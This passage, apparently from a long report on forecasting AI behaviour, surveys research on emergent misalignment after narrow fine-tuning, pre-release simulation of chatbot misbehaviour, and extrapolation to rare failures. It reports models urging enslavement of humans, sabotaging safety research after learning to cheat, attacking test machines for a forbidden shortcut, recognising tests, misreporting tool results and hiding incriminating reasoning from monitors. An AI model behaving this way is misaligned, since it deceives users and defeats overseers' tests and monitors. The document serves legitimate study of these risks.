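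Zhou and colleagues imagine six cars that each succeed on 62.5 percent of trips. One has trouble on winding roads and another in fog, while two others fail in no simple pattern. In an extreme case, a car would always succeed on straight roads and always fail on winding ones. A forecaster who knows only the average would have an expected Brier score of 0.234, but one who looks at the map would score 0. Zhou and colleagues conclude that, other things being equal, people should choose the more predictable car. This condition matters because a program that sends every customer complaint to the wrong department is also perfectly predictable. The researchers also accept that some error will remain, since another driver may swerve without warning.

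Leela's results when playing without a rook show how a forecaster could predict its score without predicting any of its moves. The handicap, the opponent's rating and the time on the clock give a fair idea of the score. But these forecasts depend on the results of earlier games. Before those games were played, people relied on intuition and were wrong. An assessor for a new kind of AI system would have no such record to learn from.

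An assessor also predicts only the outcomes that people have chosen to record. If they record whether the car arrived but not how close it came to cyclists, the assessor will not predict how close it will come to them.

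## Fine-tuned language models: predicting unwanted side effects

Developers often adapt a language model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a small, chosen set of examples. They know what they want the model to learn, but other behaviour may change too, including behaviour that nobody thought to check.

In February 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported that they had fine-tuned GPT-4o, one of OpenAI's strongest models at the time, to write computer code with security flaws. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. When a researcher asked for its philosophical thoughts, it replied that AI should enslave humans. Betley's group called the effect emergent misalignment, and *Nature* published their study in 2026.

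### The insecure-code experiment

Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) reports that the discovery was an accident. The researchers were testing whether language models could describe habits they had picked up in training. They collected 6,000 examples, each with a request for code and an answer containing a security flaw that the text never mentioned. After fine-tuning on these examples, GPT-4o rated the security of its own code at 15 out of 100, which was fair. It also rated its own alignment at only 40, so the researchers asked it everyday questions, such as what to do when bored, and some of its suggestions could have killed the user.

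The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave harmful answers 20 percent of the time on a set of eight questions and 5.9 percent of the time on a larger set of 48. Without the extra training, GPT-4o almost never gave such answers. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that Betley's group picked the eight questions afterwards, because the answers were interesting, but had fixed the 48 beforehand. The lower figure is therefore the better guide to how often the effect occurs.

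Betley's group then varied the training data to find the cause. The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler* and 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, an interview with one of the researchers, describe what happened:

| Training data | Harmful answers on other subjects |
|---|---|
| 6,000 examples of insecure code | Yes |
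| Only 500 different examples of insecure code | Few |
| The same requests with secure code | None |
| Insecure code that the user wants for a security class | Almost none |
| Insecure code only when a trigger appears in the request | Only when the trigger appears |

The answers in the security-class version contained the same flawed code as the original ones, so the flaws alone can't explain the effect. The effect seems to depend on examples in which the assistant deceives a user who never asked for a flaw.

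Researchers at Anthropic later found the effect under more realistic conditions. They trained a model on coding tasks, some of which it could pass by cheating. As it learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in ways unrelated to coding, and when they assigned it safety research, it tried to sabotage the work.

### What experts expected

Before publishing, Betley's group surveyed AI safety researchers who did not know the results. The group gave them a long list of possible findings, which mixed the real results with other plausible ones, and asked how surprising each would be. According to Evans's summary, quoted in Mowshowitz's *On Emergent Misalignment*, the researchers found the real results "highly surprising", especially the mention of Hitler and the hostility to humans. Evans told 80,000 Hours that this was "a little survey" and that he knew of no theory that had predicted the effect.

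The survey is weaker evidence of how well people predict than a set of forecasts would be, because the researchers rated their surprise instead of giving probabilities, so nobody can calculate a Brier score for them. A specific result also can't be more likely than the general kind of result it belongs to, so a researcher could have thought that training on bad code would probably cause bad behaviour elsewhere and still have been astonished by the praise of Hitler.

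After publication, several people said the result was obvious. Mowshowitz doubts that most of them had expected it, and the survey supports him. One commentator, Colin Fraser, had some claim to have predicted it. He had expected that changing some of a model's preferences would disturb others in unpredictable ways, but said the result still surprised him.

Predictions were more accurate once the first result was known. A pseudonymous commentator called Janus, who had not yet read the paper, expected the effect to be stronger in more capable models. Claude 3.7, an Anthropic model, gave an 85 percent chance that the effect would also appear in a model without the usual training as an assistant. Later experiments at least partly confirmed both predictions.

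### Why the change is so broad

A model could learn to write bad code without changing its other behaviour. In a paper for the 2026 ICLR conference, Anna Soligo and colleagues compared this narrow solution with general misbehaviour. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that Soligo's team found training reaches the general solution much more easily because that solution is more efficient and more stable. An efficient solution fits the training examples with a small change to the model's weights, and a stable one still fits them after small disturbances to the weights.

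A simple example shows how a general change to a model can be smaller than a narrow one. Suppose a model's tendency to misbehave is 2g + s on coding questions and 2g on all others, where g is a general disposition that strongly affects every answer and s affects only code. Both start at 0, and training has to raise the tendency on coding questions to 1. Setting s to 1 would do this with a change of size 1. Setting g to 0.4 and s to 0.2 would also do it, with a change of size √(0.4² + 0.2²), or about 0.45. This is the smallest change that fits the training examples, and it raises the tendency to misbehave on all other questions from 0 to 0.8.

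Evans offers a similar explanation in terms of character. Before it becomes an assistant, a language model learns from an enormous amount of human writing, which contains plenty of people who are bad in many ways but hardly anyone who behaves badly when writing Python and is otherwise kind and honest. The generally bad character is therefore easier for the model to adopt. Evans adds that nobody has a full explanation.

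Zhang and colleagues looked for the narrow solution by repeatedly training a model on risky financial advice, varying how fast it learned at each stage. No version that learned the advice as well as the others behaved clearly better on other subjects. But they tested only one model and one dataset.

### Models that did not show the effect

In May 2026 Schreiber and Goldstein reported the largest test of emergent misalignment so far. They repeated the insecure-code experiment on GPT-4o and on 12 open models, whose weights anyone can download, with between 4 billion and 671 billion weights. Each model completed 240 neutral sentences, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would", and another AI model scored the completions. Because any fine-tuning can make a model behave slightly worse, Schreiber and Goldstein compared each model with a copy fine-tuned on secure code instead.

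GPT-4o showed the effect again, but only two of the 12 open models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, showed it in both training runs. Three more showed it in one run, and the other seven in neither. Larger models were more susceptible (the correlation with size was 0.67).

These low numbers are for models fine-tuned on insecure code. Researchers at Imperial College London fine-tuned models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports tips, and the models gave harmful answers 40 percent of the time. Evans says such datasets affect weaker models too.

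The effect also appeared late in training. In five of the seven runs in which an open model became misaligned, Schreiber and Goldstein could have stopped early, with at least 90 percent of the coding skill learned and no measurable misalignment. This is some evidence against the idea that general misbehaviour is easier to learn, because it should then appear at least as early as the skill. However, "no measurable misalignment" means only that the difference was not statistically significant, so a small general shift may have begun sooner.

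Even the length of the answers can matter. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found at first that a few good examples made a misaligned model behave well almost at once. Much of this effect came from differences in length between the good and bad answers. When the lengths were equal, the researchers could switch the same model between misaligned and good behaviour repeatedly.

### Distance inside the model

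*From Data to Behavior* (2026) reports that neither human annotators nor leading language models could predict the unwanted side effects of fine-tuning by reading the training data. Researchers have therefore looked for clues inside the model.

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (August 2026), Li, Dai and colleagues tried to predict which questions would draw harmful answers from a model after harmful training. A model turns each question into a long list of numbers, called activations, as it works towards an answer. Before the harmful training, they gave the model all the questions in the training data and averaged the activations. They then measured how far the activations for each of 822 other questions were from this average. The distance is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the two lists, so it is 0 when they point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles.

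After the harmful training, questions close to the training data tended to draw the most harmful answers. The Spearman correlation between the ranking of questions by distance and their ranking by harmfulness of the answers averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. A value of −1 would mean that harmfulness fell with every increase in distance. Before the harmful training, the correlation was only −0.07, so the pattern did not arise simply because the nearby questions draw harmful answers from any model.

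The method ranks questions but does not forecast how harmful the answers will be overall. Li and colleagues present average scores for groups of up to 20 questions, and single questions are probably harder to predict. In three of the four datasets, the nearby questions were also the more open-ended ones, which leave more room for a harmful reply. Zhang and colleagues predicted scores for individual questions using activations from before the harmful training, with an R² of 0.2 to 0.5.

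Li and colleagues think their result counts against the idea that the model takes on an evil character. When they simply instructed models to act evil, distance from the training data made no difference. The format of the data also mattered, since rewriting medical advice as computer code, or code as advice, cut the rate of harmful answers by about half on average. Someone who expected a complete change of character would not have predicted either result. But these results don't rule out a partial change, and Evans describes the models as switching between their old helpful character and several bad ones.

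### Five thousand forecasting questions

Chen, Lee and colleagues turned the problem into a forecasting tournament in *Alignment Forecasting* (September 2026). Their AlignmentForecastBench has more than 5,000 questions, which combine 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 kinds of misbehaviour, such as flattery and deception. Each question asks whether fine-tuning a given model on a given dataset will make one kind of misbehaviour significantly more common, beyond the drift that harmless data cause. To find the answers, the researchers fine-tuned the models and gave each one multiple-choice tests.

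Their own forecaster uses four pieces of information:

- how strongly the dataset encourages the misbehaviour in question, as judged by an AI system that searches it for suspicious patterns
- how strongly it encourages misbehaviour of any kind
- how often this misbehaviour appeared after earlier training runs
- how often the model already shows it

A statistical formula fitted to earlier runs combines these into a probability. Chen and colleagues tested it on the five most capable models, using datasets that were not used to fit the formula. They measured accuracy with AUROC, which is 0.5 for random guessing. AUROC is the chance that a forecaster gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen case where the misbehaviour increased than to a randomly chosen case where it did not.

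| Forecaster | AUROC |
|---|---|
| The model that is about to be fine-tuned | 0.45 |
| 17 leading language models, asked directly | 0.48 to 0.65 |
| A language model trained on earlier cases | 0.68 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, given the four pieces of information | 0.79 |
| The formula | 0.80 |

The formula's Brier score was 0.134, compared with 0.25 for always answering 50 percent. That baseline is too easy to beat, because the misbehaviour increased in only about 22 percent of the test cases. Someone who knew this and always answered 22 percent would have scored 0.172, and the formula's error is about a fifth lower than that. GPT-5.6 Sol ranked the cases almost as well as the formula, but its probabilities were so badly calibrated that it scored 0.206, worse than always answering 22 percent.

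These results come from datasets of about 1,000 examples, and the researchers had deliberately put bad behaviour into many of them. Multiple-choice answers are also only a stand-in for behaviour in conversation, and an even weaker one for how often a chatbot misbehaves after release. When Chen and colleagues used the forecasts to remove suspicious examples from ordinary training data, the models did better on the multiple-choice tests, but the benefit in long conversations was unclear. More past cases may not help, because the formula's accuracy levelled off after about 1,000 cases.

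### How one trait changes another

Training a model to behave well can have side effects too. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) cite a finding that more empathetic models are more likely to promote conspiracy theories. In October 2026 they reported a study of 66 values from Anthropic's document on how its models should behave. They trained four models on one value at a time, then gave them situations in which two values conflict. If a model acted on a value in 60 percent of the situations involving it before training and 80 percent afterwards, the score was 0.5, because training had closed half the gap to 100 percent.

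To predict these scores, the researchers recorded each model's activations before training for answers that supported a value and answers that opposed it. The difference between the two sets of activations is a direction inside the model that represents the value. If two values have similar directions, training on one should strengthen the other. Predictions from the best of these methods had a correlation of 0.45 with the real effects. The correlation was only 0.05 for a baseline that compared written descriptions of the values, so two values with similar descriptions can have little effect on each other in training.

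Liu and colleagues estimate a ceiling of 0.89 for their approach, which relies on the similarity between values. Similarity is the same in both directions, but training on honesty may affect kindness more than training on kindness affects honesty. No measure of similarity can capture that difference, so a method that accounted for direction could in principle exceed this ceiling.

Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, compared several ways of forecasting such effects, also in October. They trained three models to show more of one trait and measured what happened to the others, for 24 traits in all. Some of the side effects were worrying. Training for cooperation made the models more willing to help with harmful requests, and training a model to claim that it is sentient often made it seek more power. The table gives the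 correlation between each forecast and the real side effects of training on examples:

| Basis of the forecast | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The same training on the other two models | 0.71 |
| Instructing the model to show the trait, without training it | 0.58 |
| Forecasts by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 | up to 0.35 |
| How the traits go together in people | 0.32 |
| The effect of training in the opposite direction (B on A, to predict A on B) | 0.18 |

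A small experiment, telling a model to be cooperative and observing what else changed, predicted the side effects of fine-tuning much better than Claude Opus 5.5 did. Claude reasoned from definitions of the traits and a description of the fine-tuning experiment.

Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, found a more exact regularity in November. Let p be the rate of misbehaviour on the subject of the training data, such as medicine, and q the rate on another subject, such as home repairs. Across five models and many training settings, the two rates roughly follow

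Φ⁻¹(q) = α + β × Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve (50 percent becomes 0, 84 percent becomes 1 and 98 percent becomes 2). The constants α and β depend on the two subjects. If α is −0.5 and β is 0.6, misbehaviour on 50 percent of medical questions goes with 31 percent on home repairs, and 84 percent goes with 54 percent.

When the researchers fitted the line to four models and used it to predict the fifth, the median R² was 0.67 for unsafe advice and 0.94 for flattery. The method works only after training, because it requires a measurement of p. It also requires a line already fitted to other models for the same pair of subjects, and some models don't follow that line. One had a slope of 0.16 for a pair where the others had slopes between 0.39 and 0.66.

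Changing the speed or length of training mostly moved a model along the line, so it misbehaved less on other subjects only if it also learned less of the behaviour in the training data. Retraining only the last few layers of the network made the line flatter for unsafe advice, so a model could learn that behaviour with less of it spreading to other subjects. This suggests that developers can limit the spread by restricting which parts of the network they retrain.

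### Predicting intended effects

It may be easier to predict whether training will achieve its purpose than what else it will do. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026) tested this in October 2026 with 288 proposed changes to programs that learn tasks such as estimating taxi fares. Five language models predicted each program's new score from the current program, its score and the proposed change.

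Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with an R² of 0.49, and Kimi K3 did worst, with 0.13. Opus 5.5 correctly predicted whether the score would rise or fall for 82 percent of the ideas. All five models underestimated the size of the changes. When a score rose by two standard deviations, Opus 5.5 typically predicted a rise of 1.2. GPT-4, by contrast, overestimated the size of effects when it predicted the results of survey experiments.

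An R² of 0.49 corresponds to a correlation of 0.7, twice what the same model achieved when predicting side effects in Hunter and colleagues' study. The two tests differ too much for an exact comparison, but a difference in available evidence may help explain the gap. An engineer's notes and textbooks contain plenty of evidence about what raises a score, while until 2025 hardly anyone had recorded how training on bad code affects a model's opinions.

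### Whether the surprise will last

Much of the surprise in 2025 came from gaps in knowledge that research has begun to fill. Side effects in one model resemble those in others, and activations recorded before training contain information that people miss when they read the data. Neither would be true if the effects were mostly random. But researchers developed prediction methods based on these findings after they knew about emergent misalignment, and have tested them mainly on similar effects. In *Training Model to Predict Its Own Generalization*, Qiu, Cloud and Roger trained a small model to forecast the effects of its own fine-tuning, and it beat simpler methods when the training data contained bad advice. They could not test it on very surprising effects because they failed to reproduce any in models small enough for their experiments.

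The evidence for a lasting limit is weaker. Fine-tuning is a computation with known rules, like running a cellular automaton, so a developer can find out what it does by carrying it out and testing the result. Chance plays some part, though. Evans says that repeated training on the same data produces models that differ in how misaligned they are, and three of Schreiber and Goldstein's models showed the effect in only one of two runs. Someone who doesn't know a run's random choices can forecast only the odds of a side effect.

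A harder problem is knowing what to test for. Evans describes a model his group trained on thousands of recipes, in which only the fish and seafood dishes contained poisonous ingredients. It gave sensible advice on making money quickly, but when the question mentioned the maritime industry, it suggested stealing cargo from ships. In another experiment, a model trained on 90 harmless facts about someone's tastes and life, which together fitted only Hitler, called itself Hitler and expressed his political views. After either kind of training, a developer could have asked hundreds of ordinary questions and found nothing wrong. Roli and colleagues describe this difficulty of forecasting without a list of the possible outcomes. In both of these cases, though, a developer who guessed the right subject would have found the problem with one question.

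Other people think the important part was predictable. Some alignment researchers had argued for years that current training methods would produce behaviour nobody intended, without claiming to know what it would be. This is a pattern prediction of the kind Hayek thought possible, and emergent misalignment fits it. The survey doesn't count against the prediction, since it asked about particular results.

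This prediction rules out very little, and it does not explain why seven of the 12 open models were unaffected. Someone who was always certain that the misbehaviour would increase would have a Brier score of 0.78 on AlignmentForecastBench. However, that test asks about one kind of misbehaviour at a time, while the general prediction needs only one kind to appear. People who expected an AI system to go wrong in a strange, inhuman way would also have been mistaken about this case, because the models behaved like cartoon villains.

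The general prediction was right about 2025 and gives developers a good reason to test models widely after any training, but it doesn't show which dataset to avoid. The newer methods can help with that when the danger is familiar. For side effects that nobody has seen before, the fairest test so far is probably the set of forecasts that Claude Opus 5.5 made without access to Hunter and colleagues' results. Their correlation of 0.35 accounts for only about an eighth of the variation in the rankings.

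## Released chatbots: predicting how often they misbehave

Once developers have trained a model, they can question it directly instead of predicting the effects of training, but they still have to predict how often it will misbehave when the public uses it. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) points out that a safety test typically has hundreds or thousands of questions, while popular models answer billions a day. A fault that affects one reply in 100,000 would probably not show up in such a test, but would occur 10,000 times in every billion replies.

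### Why safety tests don't reveal the rate

Developers usually test a model on questions written or picked because they were likely to cause trouble. This helps them find faults but is a poor way to learn how common those faults are. One of OpenAI's main tests, Challenging Prompts, consists of real requests that made earlier models misbehave. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety report for a model released in September, warns that error rates on this test do not represent ordinary use.

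Changes in the test score can also be a poor guide to changes in real use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, compared the test's results with real conversations. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, unsafe answers to test questions about non-violent crime fell from 7.7 percent to zero, but in real use the rate fell only from 13.2 to 11.4 per 100,000 replies. Neither model gave an unsafe answer to any test question about extremism, yet the rate in real use rose from 0.8 to 4.6 per 100,000. A test can also miss a whole kind of misbehaviour if nobody thought to write questions about it.

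A model may also recognise a test and behave better than usual. Williams and colleagues showed conversations to GPT-5.2 and asked whether each came from a test or from ordinary use. It labelled as tests at least 98.9 percent of the conversations from each group of traditional tests and 5.4 percent of real conversations. Many of the tests contained exam-style questions that identified them as tests. In two groups of tests designed to catch bad behaviour, GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning about how it would be graded or monitored in 62 and 76 percent of cases, compared with 0.12 percent in real use.

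A good test result is hard to interpret when the model may have recognised that it was being tested. For one test of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI took very hard hacking puzzles and added a forbidden shortcut, which a model could reach by attacking the computers that ran the test. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, attacked those computers in 55.4 percent of attempts, and Astra never did. But when OpenAI simulated Astra's work on more than 54,000 coding tasks from its own staff, serious warnings fell by only about 53 percent. The two exercises cover different behaviour, so test recognition need not explain the gap. Apollo, an outside group that tested Astra, found more signs of test recognition than before. According to Transformer, Apollo concluded that "low rates of misbehavior here do not provide substantial evidence" about how well aligned the model is.

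### Replaying real conversations

Williams and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, tried to estimate rates by having an unreleased model continue real conversations. Their method has five steps:

1. They pick recent conversations with the current model at random, cut each one off after a message from the user and delete the rest.
2. The unreleased model writes the next reply.
3. An automated system searches these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
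4. Another language model checks every reply for each known kind. The share of replies that it flags is the forecast.
5. After release, the researchers run the same checks on real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

If the model wrote 200,000 replies and 50 of them made false claims about using a tool, the forecast would be 25 such replies per 100,000. The sample is random, so most of it is everyday requests, as in real use. The conversations also contain few signs of a test. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1 percent of simulated conversations as tests, about the same as for real ones.

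The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. It left out business customers, conversations with attached files and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data. The researchers made their forecasts for the earlier models in hindsight. They registered forecasts for GPT-5.4 before its release and revised them afterwards using an improved simulation, but nobody on the team looked at the real rates until the revised forecasts were final.

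### How accurate the forecasts were

The simulation was good at predicting whether a kind of misbehaviour would become more or less common. Among the kinds that Challenging Prompts also covers, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation got the direction right in 12 of them (92 percent) and Challenging Prompts in 7 (54 percent). Three of Challenging Prompts' six mistakes concerned extremism, where its score was always zero and so gave no direction. Without those three cases, the simulation was right in 9 out of 10 and Challenging Prompts in 7 out of 10. Across all 20 kinds, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of 84 percent of the larger changes.

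Forecasts of the rates themselves were typically wrong by a factor of 1.5. If the real rate was 10 per 100,000, a typical forecast would be 15 or 6.7. Some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were much better than this and some much worse:

| Misbehaviour (cases per 100,000 replies) | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing what a tool returned | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
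| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Presenting as true what its own reasoning suggests is not | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, the model uses a web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had searched the web. The simulation predicted that this would almost disappear. Instead it became three times as common, at 21 times the predicted rate.

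Across 60 combinations of model and misbehaviour, the forecasts had a correlation of 0.91 with the real rates, measured on a logarithmic scale. This overstates how good the forecasts were, because some kinds of misbehaviour are a hundred times as common as others and stay that way from one model to the next. For the 20 kinds in GPT-5.4, the published figures give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation's forecasts and about 0.87 for a forecast that repeats GPT-5.2's rates.

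Overall, the simulation did not beat that no-change forecast, which Williams and colleagues used as a baseline. It was more accurate for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but its average score was no better (p = 0.66). Among the 11 kinds whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it was more accurate for 8. That comparison favours the simulation, because a no-change forecast must be wrong by at least that factor for every kind in the group, and nobody knows beforehand which kinds will be in it. Still, the simulation gave clear warning that GPT-5.4 would misreport its tools three times as often, which a no-change forecast could never do.

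The simulation predicted rates more accurately than estimates based on Challenging Prompts for six of the nine kinds of misbehaviour that both covered. The evidence for this is fairly weak (p = 0.047), and the researchers corrected a mistake in the Challenging Prompts estimates after seeing the results.

The search for new kinds of misbehaviour has succeeded once so far, when the researchers ran it on a simulation of GPT-5.1 and found calculator hacking, which first appeared in that model. But they already knew about the problem when they ran the search.

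### Where the errors came from

A forecast can fail because people's conversations with the new model differ from those with the old one, or because the simulation doesn't reproduce the conditions of real use. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 continue conversations that people had held with GPT-5.4 itself. Suppose it misbehaves in 10 of every 100,000 replies when it continues conversations from the old model, 20 when it continues conversations from GPT-5.4, and 40 in real use. The change in conversations and the faults in the simulation then each account for a factor of 2. The two errors can also cancel, as they would here if the real rate were 10.

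The largest errors came mostly from the simulation. With a perfect simulation, the worst forecast for GPT-5.4 would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was a practical problem with the software, which ran the model differently from the system ChatGPT users get. They have since fixed it.

By July 2026 the simulation had improved. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that when GPT-5.5 continued its own conversations, the simulated rates typically differed from the real ones by a factor of 1.2. That figure excludes error from changes in what people ask. OpenAI could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had changed the method too much since making them.

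Tools are harder to simulate. An AI agent working on a program may read files, run commands and contact other computers hundreds of times, and letting an unreleased model do this on live systems would be risky. Williams and colleagues had another language model generate the tools' responses. At first, a model asked to pick the real record from a pair mistook the simulated one for the real one only 11.6 percent of the time. When the model generating the responses had access to the original conversation, a copy of the code and a database of past responses, this rose to 49.5 percent, close to chance.

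Outsiders can use a less accurate version of the method. Williams and colleagues repeated it with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, and the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to a factor of 2.44. Predictions based on WildChat correctly identified which of two models would behave better 64 percent of the time.

None of these comparisons test the model that flags misbehaviour. If it misses half of all lies in both the simulation and real use, the forecast will still look accurate. For several kinds of misbehaviour, the flagging model relies on the new model's written reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol's to contain incriminating information. A forecast could therefore be too low, and the check after release would not reveal the error because it would miss the same misbehaviour.

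### What a clean sample allows

Even a perfect simulation can miss rare behaviour. If a model's true rate of harmful replies is p, the chance that it writes 100,000 replies with none harmful is (1 − p)^100,000. That chance is about 5 percent when p is 3 per 100,000, so a rate that high remains plausible. In general, if none of n replies is harmful, we can be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below about 3/n. At 3 per 100,000, the model would write about 30,000 harmful replies in every billion.

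The rate of misbehaviour that testers can rule out falls only in proportion to the size of the sample. To rule out any behaviour more common than 1 in 10 million, they would need 30 million replies without it. A behaviour that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only a 10 percent chance of appearing in a million conversations.

A few observed cases give only a rough estimate of the rate, because a count of k typically varies by about √k. A behaviour with a true rate of 4 per 100,000 will often appear 2 or 6 times in 100,000 replies, so a forecaster could easily mistake chance for a threefold difference between two models. OpenAI puts the limit of its method at about one case in 200,000 messages.

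Noticing a new kind of misbehaviour takes more cases than measuring the rate of a known kind. For GPT-5.4, the researchers searched about 700,000 real conversations and found no new kind. They assumed that their search would catch any kind that appeared at least ten times. On that assumption, they could rule out new kinds that occur in more than 2.9 per 100,000 conversations, since they would expect about 20 cases at that rate. The only evidence for the assumption is the discovery of calculator hacking.

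### Extrapolating to rare behaviour

Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, found a way to get more information from a small sample. A model's replies vary between attempts, so each question has its own probability of getting a bad reply. A question that gets a bad reply once in a thousand attempts will probably look safe if someone asks it once. The researchers therefore measured this probability, either by asking each question many times or by calculating how likely the model was to produce a particular bad reply.

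They then looked at how the worst questions get worse as the sample grows. For a question with probability p, they defined a score

ψ = −ln(−ln p),

which rises as p rises. Let ψₙ be the score that only one question in n exceeds. Their method assumes that for large n

ln(1/n) = aψₙ + b,

where a and b are constants and a is negative. They find a and b by fitting a straight line to the ten highest scores in the sample, then extend the line to larger n. In terms of the probability pₙ that goes with ψₙ, the same formula is

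−ln pₙ = c × n^(−k), with k = −1/a and c = e^(b/a).

OpenAI's formula for GPT-4's programming scores had the same form, with computing power in place of n.

Suppose that in a sample of 1,000 questions, one in 100 has a probability above 0.01 percent, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 0.1 percent. Then −ln p falls from 9.21 to 6.91, so each tenfold increase in n multiplies it by 0.75. The last three rows of this table extend the pattern:

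| One question in … | has a probability of a bad reply above |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 0.56% |
| 100,000 | 2.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 5.4% |

A developer who had asked each of the 1,000 questions once would probably have seen nothing wrong.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the mathematics of the largest values in a sample. For many kinds of data, the distribution of the largest values approaches one of three standard shapes. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel shape, which makes the line straight. Ten points are too few to test this assumption well, and the sample may not reach far enough into the tail for the line to have become straight. The method would also fail if the model responded to a few unusual questions quite differently from the rest. For example, Evans's recipe-trained model gave criminal advice only when a question touched on the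 sea, and the first thousand questions might have included none that did.

To test the method, the researchers had a model write 100,000 requests for each of several kinds of harmful instructions. They fitted the line to between 100 and 1,000 requests and forecast the worst probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72 percent of the time, but some of the others were far off, and the average error was a factor of about 50. As a baseline, they fitted a bell curve to all the scores rather than a line to the top ten. The bell curve underestimated the danger 72 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the line.

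The line's forecasts were more accurate on a less hostile task. The researchers gave a model 100,000 sets of instructions, such as to act as a health or sales assistant, and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. The line's forecasts of the model's highest probability of choosing the bad option were off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the bell curve. A model's answers to such questions may differ from what it would do in practice.

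These forecasts concern the worst single question, but small risks also add up. If each of 1,000 questions has a 0.1 percent chance of drawing a bad reply, the chance of at least one bad reply is 1 − 0.999^1,000, or about 63 percent.

### Predicting a single answer

Someone about to rely on a chatbot cares more about whether its next answer will be right than about its overall rate of mistakes. People usually judge how likely the next answer is to be right from answers they have already seen. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) asked participants to estimate how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, then showed them its answer to another question and let them revise their estimate. It collected 18,972 such judgements, on questions from 79 tasks.

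For most random pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate. When they did, they generalised as they might about another person, but language models often did not fit those generalisations. Llama-2, a model from 2023, calculated an economic quantity correctly but failed at basic arithmetic. It also solved a puzzle about footballers swapping positions and then got an almost identical one wrong.

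This can make a stronger model less reliable in use. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, and its user asks it only arithmetic questions. It gets them all right. A second model can do arithmetic and advanced calculus but not elementary calculus, and its user trusts it with all three. If the user asks the same number of questions on each subject, the second model gets a third of them wrong.

Vafa and colleagues found signs of this in eight models of the time. GPT-4 matched people's expectations best if they used a model whenever they thought it had at least a 50 percent chance of being right, but worst if they required 99 percent. The models differed little at the 99 percent level (from 0.379 to 0.392 on a scale from 0 to 1), and the researchers used a program trained on the survey to stand in for people. All eight models are now old, and people have had more practice with newer ones.

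Models are not very good at predicting their own performance either. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) asked models for their chance of success on 1,140 programming tasks before they tried them. All were overconfident, though most did better than chance at telling which tasks they could do. A model's activations contain better information, and *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (February 2026) used them to predict success in mathematics and programming before the model wrote anything. The paper also found that what is difficult for a model differs systematically from what people find difficult, which helps explain why people's guesses go wrong.

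Levy, Goldberg and Stickland (2026), in *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, trained a separate forecaster for each of two predictions. After seeing a model's reasoning and answer once, one forecaster estimates how likely the model is to give the same answer again. The other estimates how much the answer depends on each part of the question. To get training data, the researchers ran the model ten times on each question and ten more with each part removed. They compared the forecasters with two leading language models that read the same reasoning. The table gives the rank correlations with the real behaviour of Qwen3.5-2B, a small open model:

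| Forecaster | Will it repeat its answer? | Which parts of the question matter? |
|---|---|---|
| Trained forecaster | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.27 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.22 | 0.42 |

The written reasoning therefore contains clues that a capable reader misses, and these clues are partly specific to the subject. In tests with another model, forecasters trained on two sets of questions predicted repeat answers poorly on a third, with correlations between 0.005 and 0.24. A little training on the third set raised the correlations to between 0.19 and 0.54.

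In November, *Context-Answer Metamodels* (He and Jiralerspong, 2026) trained a network to predict a model's average activations during an answer from its activations as it read the prompt, before the answer began. The training data came from 500,000 prompts and four different answers that the model wrote to each. The predictions kept improving as the number of prompts grew, and they also worked on two collections of prompts that were not in the training data.

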